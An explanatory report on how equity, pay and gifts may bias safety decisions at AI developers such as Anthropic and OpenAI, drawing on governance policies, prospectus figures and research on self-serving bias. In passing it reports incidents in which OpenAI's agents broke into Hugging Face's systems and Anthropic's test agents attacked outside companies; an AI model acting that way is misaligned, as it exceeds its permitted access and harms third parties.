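# Personal incentives and safety decisions at AI developers

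## Safety decisions, pay and conflicts of interest

At large AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, a fairly small group of people judges whether a new model is safe enough to train, use or release. These people also draw salaries, own shares, hope for promotion and occasionally accept gifts, so a cautious judgment can cost them money. Auditors, doctors and bankers have argued for decades about how much such rewards distort honest judgment and which rules help. The argument is fairly new for AI developers, and the sums are far larger than most professions have had to deal with.

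### Who decides what

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement from November 2026, follows a model through research, internal deployment (the developer's own staff put it to work) and external deployment (customers get it), with the disclosure of incidents as a further step. Somebody has to make a call at each point. Five of these calls matter most for safety:

- Whether to train a model, or to train it further. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model at the highest capability level, "Critical", needs safeguards while it is still in development.
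- Whether to use it internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, permits this when the risk left over after safeguards falls within what the company accepts.
- Whether to release it, and with what protections. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards as a result.
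- Whether to pause. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI in August 2026 stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold.
- Whether to report an incident, to whom, and how fast. OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but many details took more than a month to come out, as Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* recounts.

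Executives make the final decision on most safety questions. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

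OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), has the authority to delay one until its concerns are resolved. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so some of this may change.

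Other people never make the final decision but shape the evidence for it. Risk evaluators, who judge whether a model is safe enough, choose the tests and decide how hard to push the model for its best performance. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, though it thought the resulting risk was low. Nobody has suggested that money influenced this, but it shows how much a technical choice that no board member would notice can affect the evidence.

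Advisers give expert opinions on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Outside evaluators test models or review the company's reasoning. For example, the nonprofit METR analysed the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve their selection.

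The trustees' power is limited. They elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A private interest can only sway a decision that leaves room for judgment, and these decisions leave a lot. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic can now pause whenever it thinks fit, but its promise to delay mainly covers cases where it has a clear lead over competitors. That same month, Anthropic also wrote that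 ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". There may be good reasons for both changes, but they make safety decisions depend more on the judgment of the people making them.

### How the pay works

Fortune (2026) reported base salaries above $400,000 at Anthropic, but a delayed launch affects employees' pay mainly through their equity, because salaries barely change. Equity mostly comes as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted (the exercise price), so it has value only to the extent that the share price rises above the exercise price. An RSU is a promise of a share, and it keeps some value even if the share price falls. Both normally vest, which means that the employee comes to own the promised equity on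 a set schedule.

Take an invented risk evaluator who joins a developer in February 2026 on $400,000 a year, with 50,000 RSUs and 20,000 options at an exercise price of $17.66. A quarter of the equity vests after one year and the rest month by month over the following three. The company lists on the stock exchange in November at $83 a share. (Both prices are Anthropic's own; the person and the package are made up.)

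| | At hiring, $17.66 a share | At listing, $83 | After a 10% fall, $74.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 RSUs | $883,000 | $4,150,000 | $3,735,000 |
| 20,000 options | $0 | $1,306,800 | $1,140,800 |
| Total equity | $883,000 | $5,456,800 | $4,875,800 |

A 1% fall in the share price costs this evaluator $58,100, and a 10% fall costs $581,000, or about seventeen months' salary. None of the equity has vested on the day of the listing, so an evaluator who resigns or loses the job before February 2027 forfeits all of it.

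Even vested shares are hard to sell before a company lists, so private companies arrange tender offers in which staff may sell some of their shares. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares back to the company, with a cap of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Once a company lists, staff can sell their shares on the stock market, though usually after a waiting period.

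Executives often also negotiate acceleration on a change of control, which means their unvested equity vests early if another company buys the developer. In some agreements it vests as soon as the sale happens, which gives the executive a direct reason to favour a sale. In others it vests early only if the new owner also dismisses the executive, which works more like insurance against losing the equity.

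### What the executives hold

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the fullest account of the pay tables. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025, including $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units and $4.03 million in options. Most of the rest was personal security and a share buyback. Daniela Amodei, the president and Dario's sister, received $16.41 million, with the same salary and equity. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, Reuters placed Dario Amodei's pay in the middle ranks for technology chiefs. The average for S&P 500 companies was $22.8 million.

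Pay tables value equity on the day of the grant, though, and at a fast-growing company that figure is soon out of date. The 1,717,000 RSUs that made up the $9.26 million were worth about $30 million by the end of 2025 and are worth $142.5 million at the listing price.

The 2026 grants were bigger. In February each Amodei received 1,431,490 options at $17.66 and 2,374,010 RSUs, and in July another 537,430 RSUs. At $83 a share, these grants are worth roughly $335 million to each of them. The RSUs would pay out only once the registration statement for the listing took effect. Private companies commonly attach such a condition, partly so that staff do not owe tax on shares they cannot sell. The condition also meant that through the summer and autumn of 2026, while both Amodeis were helping to decide on releases and disclosures, a large award to each of them depended on the listing going ahead.

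That condition probably added little, given what the founders already owned. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders holds between 231 and 244 million shares, worth $19 to $20 billion at the listing price. The conditional RSUs are a little over 1% of that. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The pledge is not legally binding, and a founder who honours it would still keep nearly $4 billion. Someone who plans to fund good causes with shares also has an unselfish reason to want the price to rise, and that can bias their judgment too.

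Krishna Rao, the finance chief, is a clearer example because Rao joined as a hired executive. Rao's reported pay for 2025 was only $720,250, with no new equity, but the 2024 hiring grant included 14 million options at $1.30. (Reuters reported 1.4 million, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, but the vested, unvested and exercised options in the filed version add up to exactly 14 million.) At the end of 2025, 8,166,670 of these had not vested. At a share price of $17.66, each was worth $16.36, which gives the $134 million listed in the prospectus as the value of Rao's acceleration clause. The clause applies if Rao loses the job around a change of control, or if a buyer cancels the awards without compensation, so it mostly serves as insurance. In February 2026 Rao received another 1,122,840 options and 1,862,140 RSUs, worth about $228 million at the listing price.

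All three executives have had severance agreements since October 2026. If the company dismisses them without cause, or they leave for good reason, the Amodeis receive 24 months' salary and Rao receives 12, and each gets an extra year of vesting. Severance has some benefit for safety, because it reduces the financial loss to an executive who is forced out for blocking a launch.

Anthropic's shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50 when trading began on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the co-founders up to 365, while other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders will therefore be making safety decisions for up to a year while holding large stakes they cannot yet sell.

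OpenAI has disclosed much less. In June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out listing this year. Most of what outsiders know about its executives' wealth came out in court, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the title uses Singapore dollars).

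Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts his salary at about $76,000. But CNA's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* reported that a court document listed more than $2 billion of his investments in companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. He testified that he had recused himself from the key discussions. He has also come to regret having no equity. In an interview summarised in Dina's *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026), he called its absence a "big trust-destroying thing", since most people do not think about the world that way. This is a reasonable concern, because a visible stake at least lets outsiders see where a person's interest lies.

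### What a conflict of interest is

Much of medicine still uses the definition of a conflict of interest that the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A professional's primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. Secondary interests include income and reputation. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. Thompson added that the secondary interest is usually legitimate, and that the conflict exists whether or not the person gives in to it. Outsiders can rarely see motives, so they need rules that don't depend on knowing them.

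A risk evaluator's primary duty is to judge danger accurately. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of humanity surviving AI. There is no reason to doubt this, and Thompson's definition does not require doubting it. Someone who feels this way can still be in a position where finding danger would make them poorer.

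According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgment and some interest tends to make that judgment less reliable than it would normally be. The interest can be money, loyalty or friendship. A cook in the company canteen may own as many shares as a risk evaluator, but the cook has no conflict of interest under this definition because nobody relies on the cook's judgment about biological weapons.

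People confuse conflicts of interest with bribes, gifts and ordinary performance pay. A bribe is a deal in which one side gives a benefit and the other agrees to do a particular thing in return, but a conflict of interest needs no deal. A gift creates a conflict only if the recipient owes somebody an honest judgment about the giver or the giver's affairs. Ordinary performance pay rewards people for doing their job well, and it goes wrong when the thing measured doesn't match their duty. A company can reasonably pay a sales manager by sales, but if it pays a risk evaluator by the number of models released, it rewards the evaluator for supporting a release rather than opposing it.

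Commercial pressure on the whole company is harder to separate from personal incentives. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It would have to keep selling to meet those bills even if everyone who worked there drew a flat salary. A rough test is to ask how much of the pressure would remain if each decision-maker had fixed pay and no shares. The remainder is commercial pressure, which pay rules would not reduce. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", in a message that Hindustan Times printed in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise concerns the company rather than the conflicts of interest of the people inside it, although equity links the two by tying employees'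 wealth to the company's fortunes.

A selective reward is a benefit given to chosen individuals and not to everyone of their rank, often because of the decisions they influence. A side payment is a selective reward that comes from outside the organisation's ordinary pay system. The percentage of Altman's family fund that Brockman disclosed in court appears to be one. Capture occurs when an oversight body serves the interests of those it is meant to check. Economists first used the word for regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate, but it also applies to board committees. Executives can capture a committee by rewarding its members, by choosing friendly members, or by controlling what its members read.

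Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, described a more diffuse problem in *Republic, Lost* (2011), a book about the United States Congress. He argued that members of Congress should depend on the voters but have also come to depend on the few people who fund campaigns, and that they adjust to what those people care about, often without noticing. This can happen without anyone taking a bribe or even behaving badly. Lessig called it dependence corruption, meaning that an institution that ought to depend on one thing has come to depend on another.

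The idea of a conflict of interest needs some adjusting before it fits a company, because employees are supposed to care about shareholders to some degree. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Yet NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the company explained its executives' equity awards as a way to retain leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. That rationale covers only the stockholders' interests, so the other two have to rely on conscience, reputation and the trust.

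### Four invented cases

If a developer gives every employee the same number of shares, there is no selective reward or side payment, and it would be odd to speak of capture. The risk evaluators still have a conflict of interest, unlike the canteen cook, because their job requires a judgment that the shares could influence. Davis's wording doesn't handle this case well. If every evaluator at every developer owns equity, then judgment influenced by equity is what "normally" happens, and the conflict seems to vanish by definition. Comparing these evaluators with an equally competent one who has no stake would fix the problem. Lessig's idea probably describes this case best, since a whole department has come to depend on the share price without anyone doing anything wrong.

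Now suppose the head of evaluations receives $200,000 if a new model launches by the end of the quarter. This selective reward creates a strong conflict of interest, although it is an open part of the company's pay system and involves no agreement about what the tests will find. If a delay reduced the share price by 1%, the evaluator described above would lose $58,100 in equity. The bonus is more than three times as much, and it depends on a single decision that its recipient largely controls. Because the bonus expires at the end of the quarter, missing that deadline by two weeks would cost the recipient the full $200,000, whereas a bonus paid whenever the model launched would only arrive later.

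In the third case, the chief executive privately gives a member of the board's safety committee a valuable gift, perhaps a stake in a personal investment fund. They never discuss the committee's work. The gift is a selective reward and a side payment, and it creates a conflict of interest because the member's duty is to check the chief executive. It becomes a bribe only if the two have an understanding about a vote. Whether the committee is captured depends on its other members. One grateful member out of five may change nothing, but a grateful member with the deciding vote could change the committee's decisions. The secrecy adds to the harm, because colleagues who knew about the gift could at least discount that member's opinion.

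Last, an outside adviser might work unpaid in the hope that the developer will offer a job. The adviser has received no money, and the company may not know about this hope, so there is no selective reward. There is still a conflict of interest by Thompson's and Davis's definitions, because the prospect of a career gives the adviser a reason to be agreeable. Rules that cover only payments will miss this conflict. For example, Anthropic's ban on financial interests among its outside reviewers would not obviously apply to someone who only wants to work there. The company also asks for reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid, and that criterion might apply if someone asks about the reviewer's plans.

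## How a personal stake biases honest judgment

In 2000 Gary Shamis, speaking for the American accounting profession, told the stock market regulator that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He probably meant it. Less than two years later the energy company Enron collapsed, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) quote the testimony in support of a theory they call moral seduction, which holds that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and that most professionals never notice they are giving in to them.

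Economists had mostly modelled a biased audit as a deliberate choice to collude with the client for money. Deliberate and unintended bias call for different rules. The threat of prison may deter an auditor who knows the honest answer and misreports it, and there may be an incriminating email. An auditor who sincerely believes the convenient answer doesn't think the threat applies to them, and there is no email to find. The regulator's commissioners spent part of their 2000 hearings looking for such an email. The accounting firms replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had corrupted a single audit. Moore and colleagues think this is about as informative as failing to prove that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer.

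An accounting researcher named Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's call for more data had some merit. By 1999 the big accounting firms made 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, but studies of whether this affected their audits reached conflicting results. Experiments provide better evidence for moral seduction.

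### How people come to believe what pays them

People with a stake in a conclusion look harder for evidence that supports it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side had to name districts comparable to its own, and both sides' choices showed a self-serving bias. The economist David Autor points out in lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), that some of those answers may have been tactical. Still, a risk evaluator has the same kind of freedom when choosing which earlier model to compare a new one with.

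People also hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. An evaluator accepts every reassuring result but re-runs the test after an alarming one, in case the setup was faulty, and goes with the second result. The dangerous model now passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, or 49% if the evaluator allows another re-run after a second alarming result. Nobody has falsified anything, and checking an alarming result is good practice, but checking only the alarming results makes the dangerous model more likely to pass.

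The third part of the mechanism is that the steps are small, so moral seduction can become deliberate fraud. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. A year later the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean explaining why last year's accounts were fine. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are running a cover-up.

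They offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, but it is probably incomplete. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, and the firm's leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron, which looks more like a decision than a gradual slide.

### Do people believe their own biased judgments?

Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of one lawsuit, in which a Texas motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. In 1993, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues gave the case file, in which the facts were unclear, to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. They randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and asked what the judge had awarded and what settlement would be fair. All the students read the same material and were offered a small reward for an accurate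 prediction. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their fair settlements $17,709 higher. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap in predictions was nearly half the award.

In a follow-up, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told some participants their role before they read the file and others only afterwards. When participants knew their roles from the start, 28% of pairs failed to settle, against 6% when they learned them later. This suggests that the bias arises while people are reading, because the order shouldn't matter if they merely shade their answers to suit their side.

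That result has held up only in part. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the pattern was the same and was explained by how people weighed the legal arguments. It seems fair to trust the direction of the original finding but not its size.

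*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a bonus for recommending one of them. Some learned which investment carried the bonus before they judged the quality of the two, while others learned it after judging but before giving their advice. Both groups had the same financial reason to mislead the client. Those who learned about the bonus before judging recommended the investment that carried it more often, presumably because they could still convince themselves it was better.

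This kind of self-deception may be partly deliberate. In later experiments with more than 9,000 participants, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) let people choose the order in which they saw information. About 30% preferred the order that made it harder to fool themselves, while over 40% preferred the one that made it easier.

### Role or money?

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers asked half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

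The effect was modest, but the incentive was very weak, since there was no real client and no money at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The results did not support the prediction that people find it easier to go along with someone else's biased figure than to produce one themselves. It made no difference whether the auditors worked out their own figure first.

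In a second experiment Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent. The agents advised their clients openly. Then they gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. An agent who had only been playing a part should have dropped it at this point. A third experiment repeated the exercise with another 112 people and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The private estimates came out like this:

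| | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Midpoint | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $13.7 million | $14 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $13.9 million | $14 million |

The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

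The second experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for further business from the client. The type of payment made no detectable difference to their private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, leaned towards their client. The researchers suggest that money is such an obvious reason for taking a side that people can do it without changing their minds, whereas people who take a side out of loyalty have no such obvious explanation.

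I would not put much weight on the absence of a money effect, though.

Only 56 people played agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and those who shared in the gains earned 50 cents for every million dollars on the price. The hypothetical evaluator in the previous section, with $5.5 million in equity, has far more at stake. The experiment does show that a flat fee is not enough to make people neutral. A later section considers a proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, but they would still be working for the developer.

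In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), law professor Holger Spamann found a larger effect of role with no money involved. He had 391 students argue a mock Supreme Court case in class, in randomly assigned roles, and then predict the real outcome. Of those who had argued for the petitioner, 50% predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued the other side. Most had received their role less than an hour earlier. Spamann adds that this gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all, so an average effect doesn't mean that everyone is a little biased.

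### Gifts and meals

Gifts seem to work somewhat differently. In Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2017), participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client, and one producer could first give them a small gift. Participants earned nothing extra by choosing either product and would not deal with the producer again. They still strongly favoured the giver at the client's expense, although they understood what the gift was for. This looks more like a felt obligation than a mistaken belief, and understanding a gift's purpose doesn't protect the recipient from its influence.

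The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared American records of drug companies' payments to doctors with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, for nearly 280,000 doctors and four heavily promoted drugs. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal had 18% higher odds of prescribing the promoted cholesterol drug over its competitors, and more than twice the odds for the promoted antidepressant. Doctors who accepted more meals tended to prescribe the promoted drugs more often. The antidepressant was still rarely prescribed, making up less than 1% of prescriptions in its class.

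These figures show an association, not a cause, as DeJong and colleagues said. Sales representatives have good reason to take lunch to doctors who already like their drug, and those doctors may be keener to attend. The timing doesn't show whether the meals changed prescribing either, because the payment records covered only August to December 2013 while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so some prescriptions came before the meals.

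Later work strengthens the case for a causal effect. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies of industry payments and prescribing. Thirty found a positive association in every analysis, and none found only null results. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) followed the same doctors over time and found that they prescribed more of a drug in the months just after a payment, with no sign of a rise beforehand. They also found that the drop in the quality of the drugs prescribed was too small to matter much to patients. Doctors who took payments switched patients to cheap generic versions just as quickly as other doctors. A meal may sway a doctor's choice between two similar drugs without leading to anything plainly harmful.

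### Judging a model's risk

Nobody appears to have measured how a personal stake biases judgment among the staff of AI developers. Whether equity makes a risk evaluator more lenient, and by how much, can only be inferred from studies of students, auditors and doctors.

Some features of risk evaluation make the inference more plausible. The motorcycle and auditing experiments deliberately used ambiguous cases, since a clear answer leaves little room for bias, and the evidence on a model's dangers is often ambiguous too. Feedback also comes late. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, doubted that experience would rid negotiators of the bias, because it would take many disappointing verdicts to persuade them to blame their own judgment rather than unfair judges. Risk evaluators get even less correction. A developer can release a model on bad reasoning and see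 no harm for months, or ever, so the decision will look sound.

Evaluators' judgment also depends on whom they answer to. Moore and colleagues draw on research showing that people who must justify themselves to an audience with known views drift towards those views. People think more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and can't guess what it wants to hear. An evaluator who reports to an executive with a launch date knows what the executive wants to hear.

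On the other hand, many safety staff took the job because they fear the technology, and a mistake could harm them and their families along with everyone else. The experiments on roles suggest that their work could also bias them toward overrating the danger. If less than an hour spent preparing and arguing one side of a case can change a law student's prediction, a year spent trying to make models misbehave might have a similar effect. That could offset some of the bias from equity, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel exactly.

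Telling people to be fair does very little to reduce this bias. Spamann reminded some students that they were now neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect. Babcock and her colleagues found that people who heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. A €100 prize for accuracy didn't help either, in a simulated criminal case that Stark and Milyavsky cite.

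Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case is a more effective way to reduce bias, at least for students. When Babcock and colleagues had 98 business students do this with the motorcycle case, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions of the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers working on real cases, perhaps because the lawyers had a greater stake in them. Stark and Milyavsky found that, among 468 law students, the exercise reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in judgments of what was fair. If that result carries over to AI developers, having evaluators write out the case against a release might help them judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but help less in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

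Fixed thresholds and written predictions should help for the same reason that learning one's role late helped. A developer can't hide employees' shares from them, but it can have them write down which results would count as dangerous, and how many re-runs they will allow, before they know which reading of the results would favour a launch. This works only if the threshold stays fixed, and the changes to Anthropic's policy show that thresholds can be replaced by looser judgments when the evidence gets harder to interpret.

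Using several judges helps if they don't all share the same stake. Suppose each judge's error consists of a shared bias and some random noise. Averaging nine judges cuts the typical noise to a third but leaves the shared bias unchanged. In the company-valuation experiments, averaging more sellers' agents would have made the estimate more precise but no less biased, while the midpoint between the two sides' estimates was within $300,000 of the professors' figure. Inside an AI developer, almost everyone with equity is in effect a seller's agent. Judges with no stake would help, and so might a few whose reputation depends on finding problems the others missed.

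## Should people who assess risk hold company shares?

One way to get a judge with no stake is to stop paying the judge in shares. Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposed this for AI developers in a post of only four paragraphs. The argument has four premises, the last two mostly implicit:

- AI developers pay nearly all their staff, including risk evaluators, largely in equity.
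- A warning that stops a release lowers the value of that equity.
- The prospect of a large personal loss affects what evaluators conclude, or whether they speak up.
- Paying evaluators in cash would remove the loss, at a cost the company can bear.

There is little reason to doubt the first premise, that risk evaluators receive equity. When a reader asked who counts as a risk evaluator, Scholl named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), and cited job advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that even these people receive equity. Another commenter said a mid-level researcher earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity.

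Holdings have probably grown a lot since then. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's staff may have promised about $23 billion of shares to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company has 5,300 employees, so the pledges alone average more than $4 million per employee, although early staff presumably made most of them. No developer appears to have published what its risk evaluators hold.

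### What a warning costs

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the second premise. In it, the company warns investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, at a near-term cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a passage saying that such decisions "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". Companies include warnings like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't infer from them how large the cost would be.

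How much a risk warning costs the company depends on what work it stops. A two-week delay to repair a safeguard may cost almost nothing, and a reputation for care may even attract customers. Stopping work on AI that improves AI would be far more expensive. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes this work the core of the business plan and claims that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

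The expected cost to the person who gives the warning is:

personal loss = stake × fall in value if the company heeds the warning × chance that it does

Suppose an evaluator with $8 million in equity is about to report that a new model is too dangerous to release. If there is a 30% chance that the company would cancel the release, and cancelling it would lower the share price by 10% (both percentages are invented), the evaluator's expected loss is $8 million × 0.10 × 0.30, or $240,000. For a founder with $20 billion in equity, it is $600 million. An evaluator who is paid only in cash and owns no shares would lose nothing from the fall in share price.

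The formula implies that giving evaluators more authority makes their conflict of interest worse. If the company had bound itself to follow this evaluator's finding, the chance of it acting on the finding would be 100% and the expected loss would be $800,000. An evaluator whom everyone ignores loses no money by being honest. Very drastic warnings can also carry a small expected loss. Advice to leave the AI race might take 70% off the share price if followed, but if there is only a 2% chance that anyone acts on it, the expected loss is $112,000.

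A warning can still cost an evaluator money under cash pay, because it could lead to dismissal. Suppose the company replaces the $8 million with $2 million a year in cash for four years, and the evaluator's next-best job would pay $1 million a year less. If a warning raises the chance of dismissal by five percentage points with two years left, its expected cost to the evaluator is $100,000. Cash still reduces the total cost, because evaluators with unvested equity can lose their jobs too. But a very generous cash package gives the evaluator a strong reason to keep the job.

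### What silence costs

Shareholders also lose money if a dangerous release goes wrong, so equity gives them some reason to be careful. Suppose the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cut the share price by 80%. By then, the evaluator will have sold half of their shares and the founder none. A warning still has only a 30% chance of preventing the disaster.

| | Evaluator with $8 million | Founder with $20 billion | Evaluator paid in cash |
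|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from giving the warning | $240,000 | $600 million | $0 |
| Expected loss it avoids | $19,200 | $96 million | $0 |
| Net cost of the warning | $220,800 | $504 million | $0 |

The size of the stake and the chance that the company listens affect both kinds of loss equally, so neither determines which is larger. With these numbers, the evaluator would expect to benefit financially from giving a warning only if the chance of disaster is above 25%, and the founder only if it is above 12.5%. Both shareholders would therefore expect to make money from the release of a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which few people would want a company to release.

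Equity is a better incentive when a precaution costs the company little. If a delay would cost 1% of the share price, the evaluator's threshold falls to 2.5%. Shares therefore make people careful about dangers that threaten the company more than the precaution does, so they don't always make people less careful.

The fear of a disaster may be too weak to offset the cost of a warning. A shareholder can lose at most the value of the shares, however much harm the model does to everyone else. If the disaster killed everybody, the lost share value would hardly matter, and an evaluator who fears dying has that reason for caution without owning shares. A rival might also release a similar model and cause the same disaster anyway, so the shareholder could lose money by giving a warning without preventing the harm.

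The loss may also come after staff have sold their shares. Those who sold in the 2025 buyback that The Decoder described would keep that money even if a disaster happened in 2027. Founders who have to hold their shares for longer have a better incentive in this one respect, because they are more likely to still own shares when the loss comes.

Incidents so far have not obviously cost shareholders much. Anthropic disclosed in late July 2026 that its test agents had attacked outside companies, as Hindustan Times reports, and less than four months later it listed at a record valuation. Investors might react very differently to an incident that killed people.

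### Staff who hold the shares

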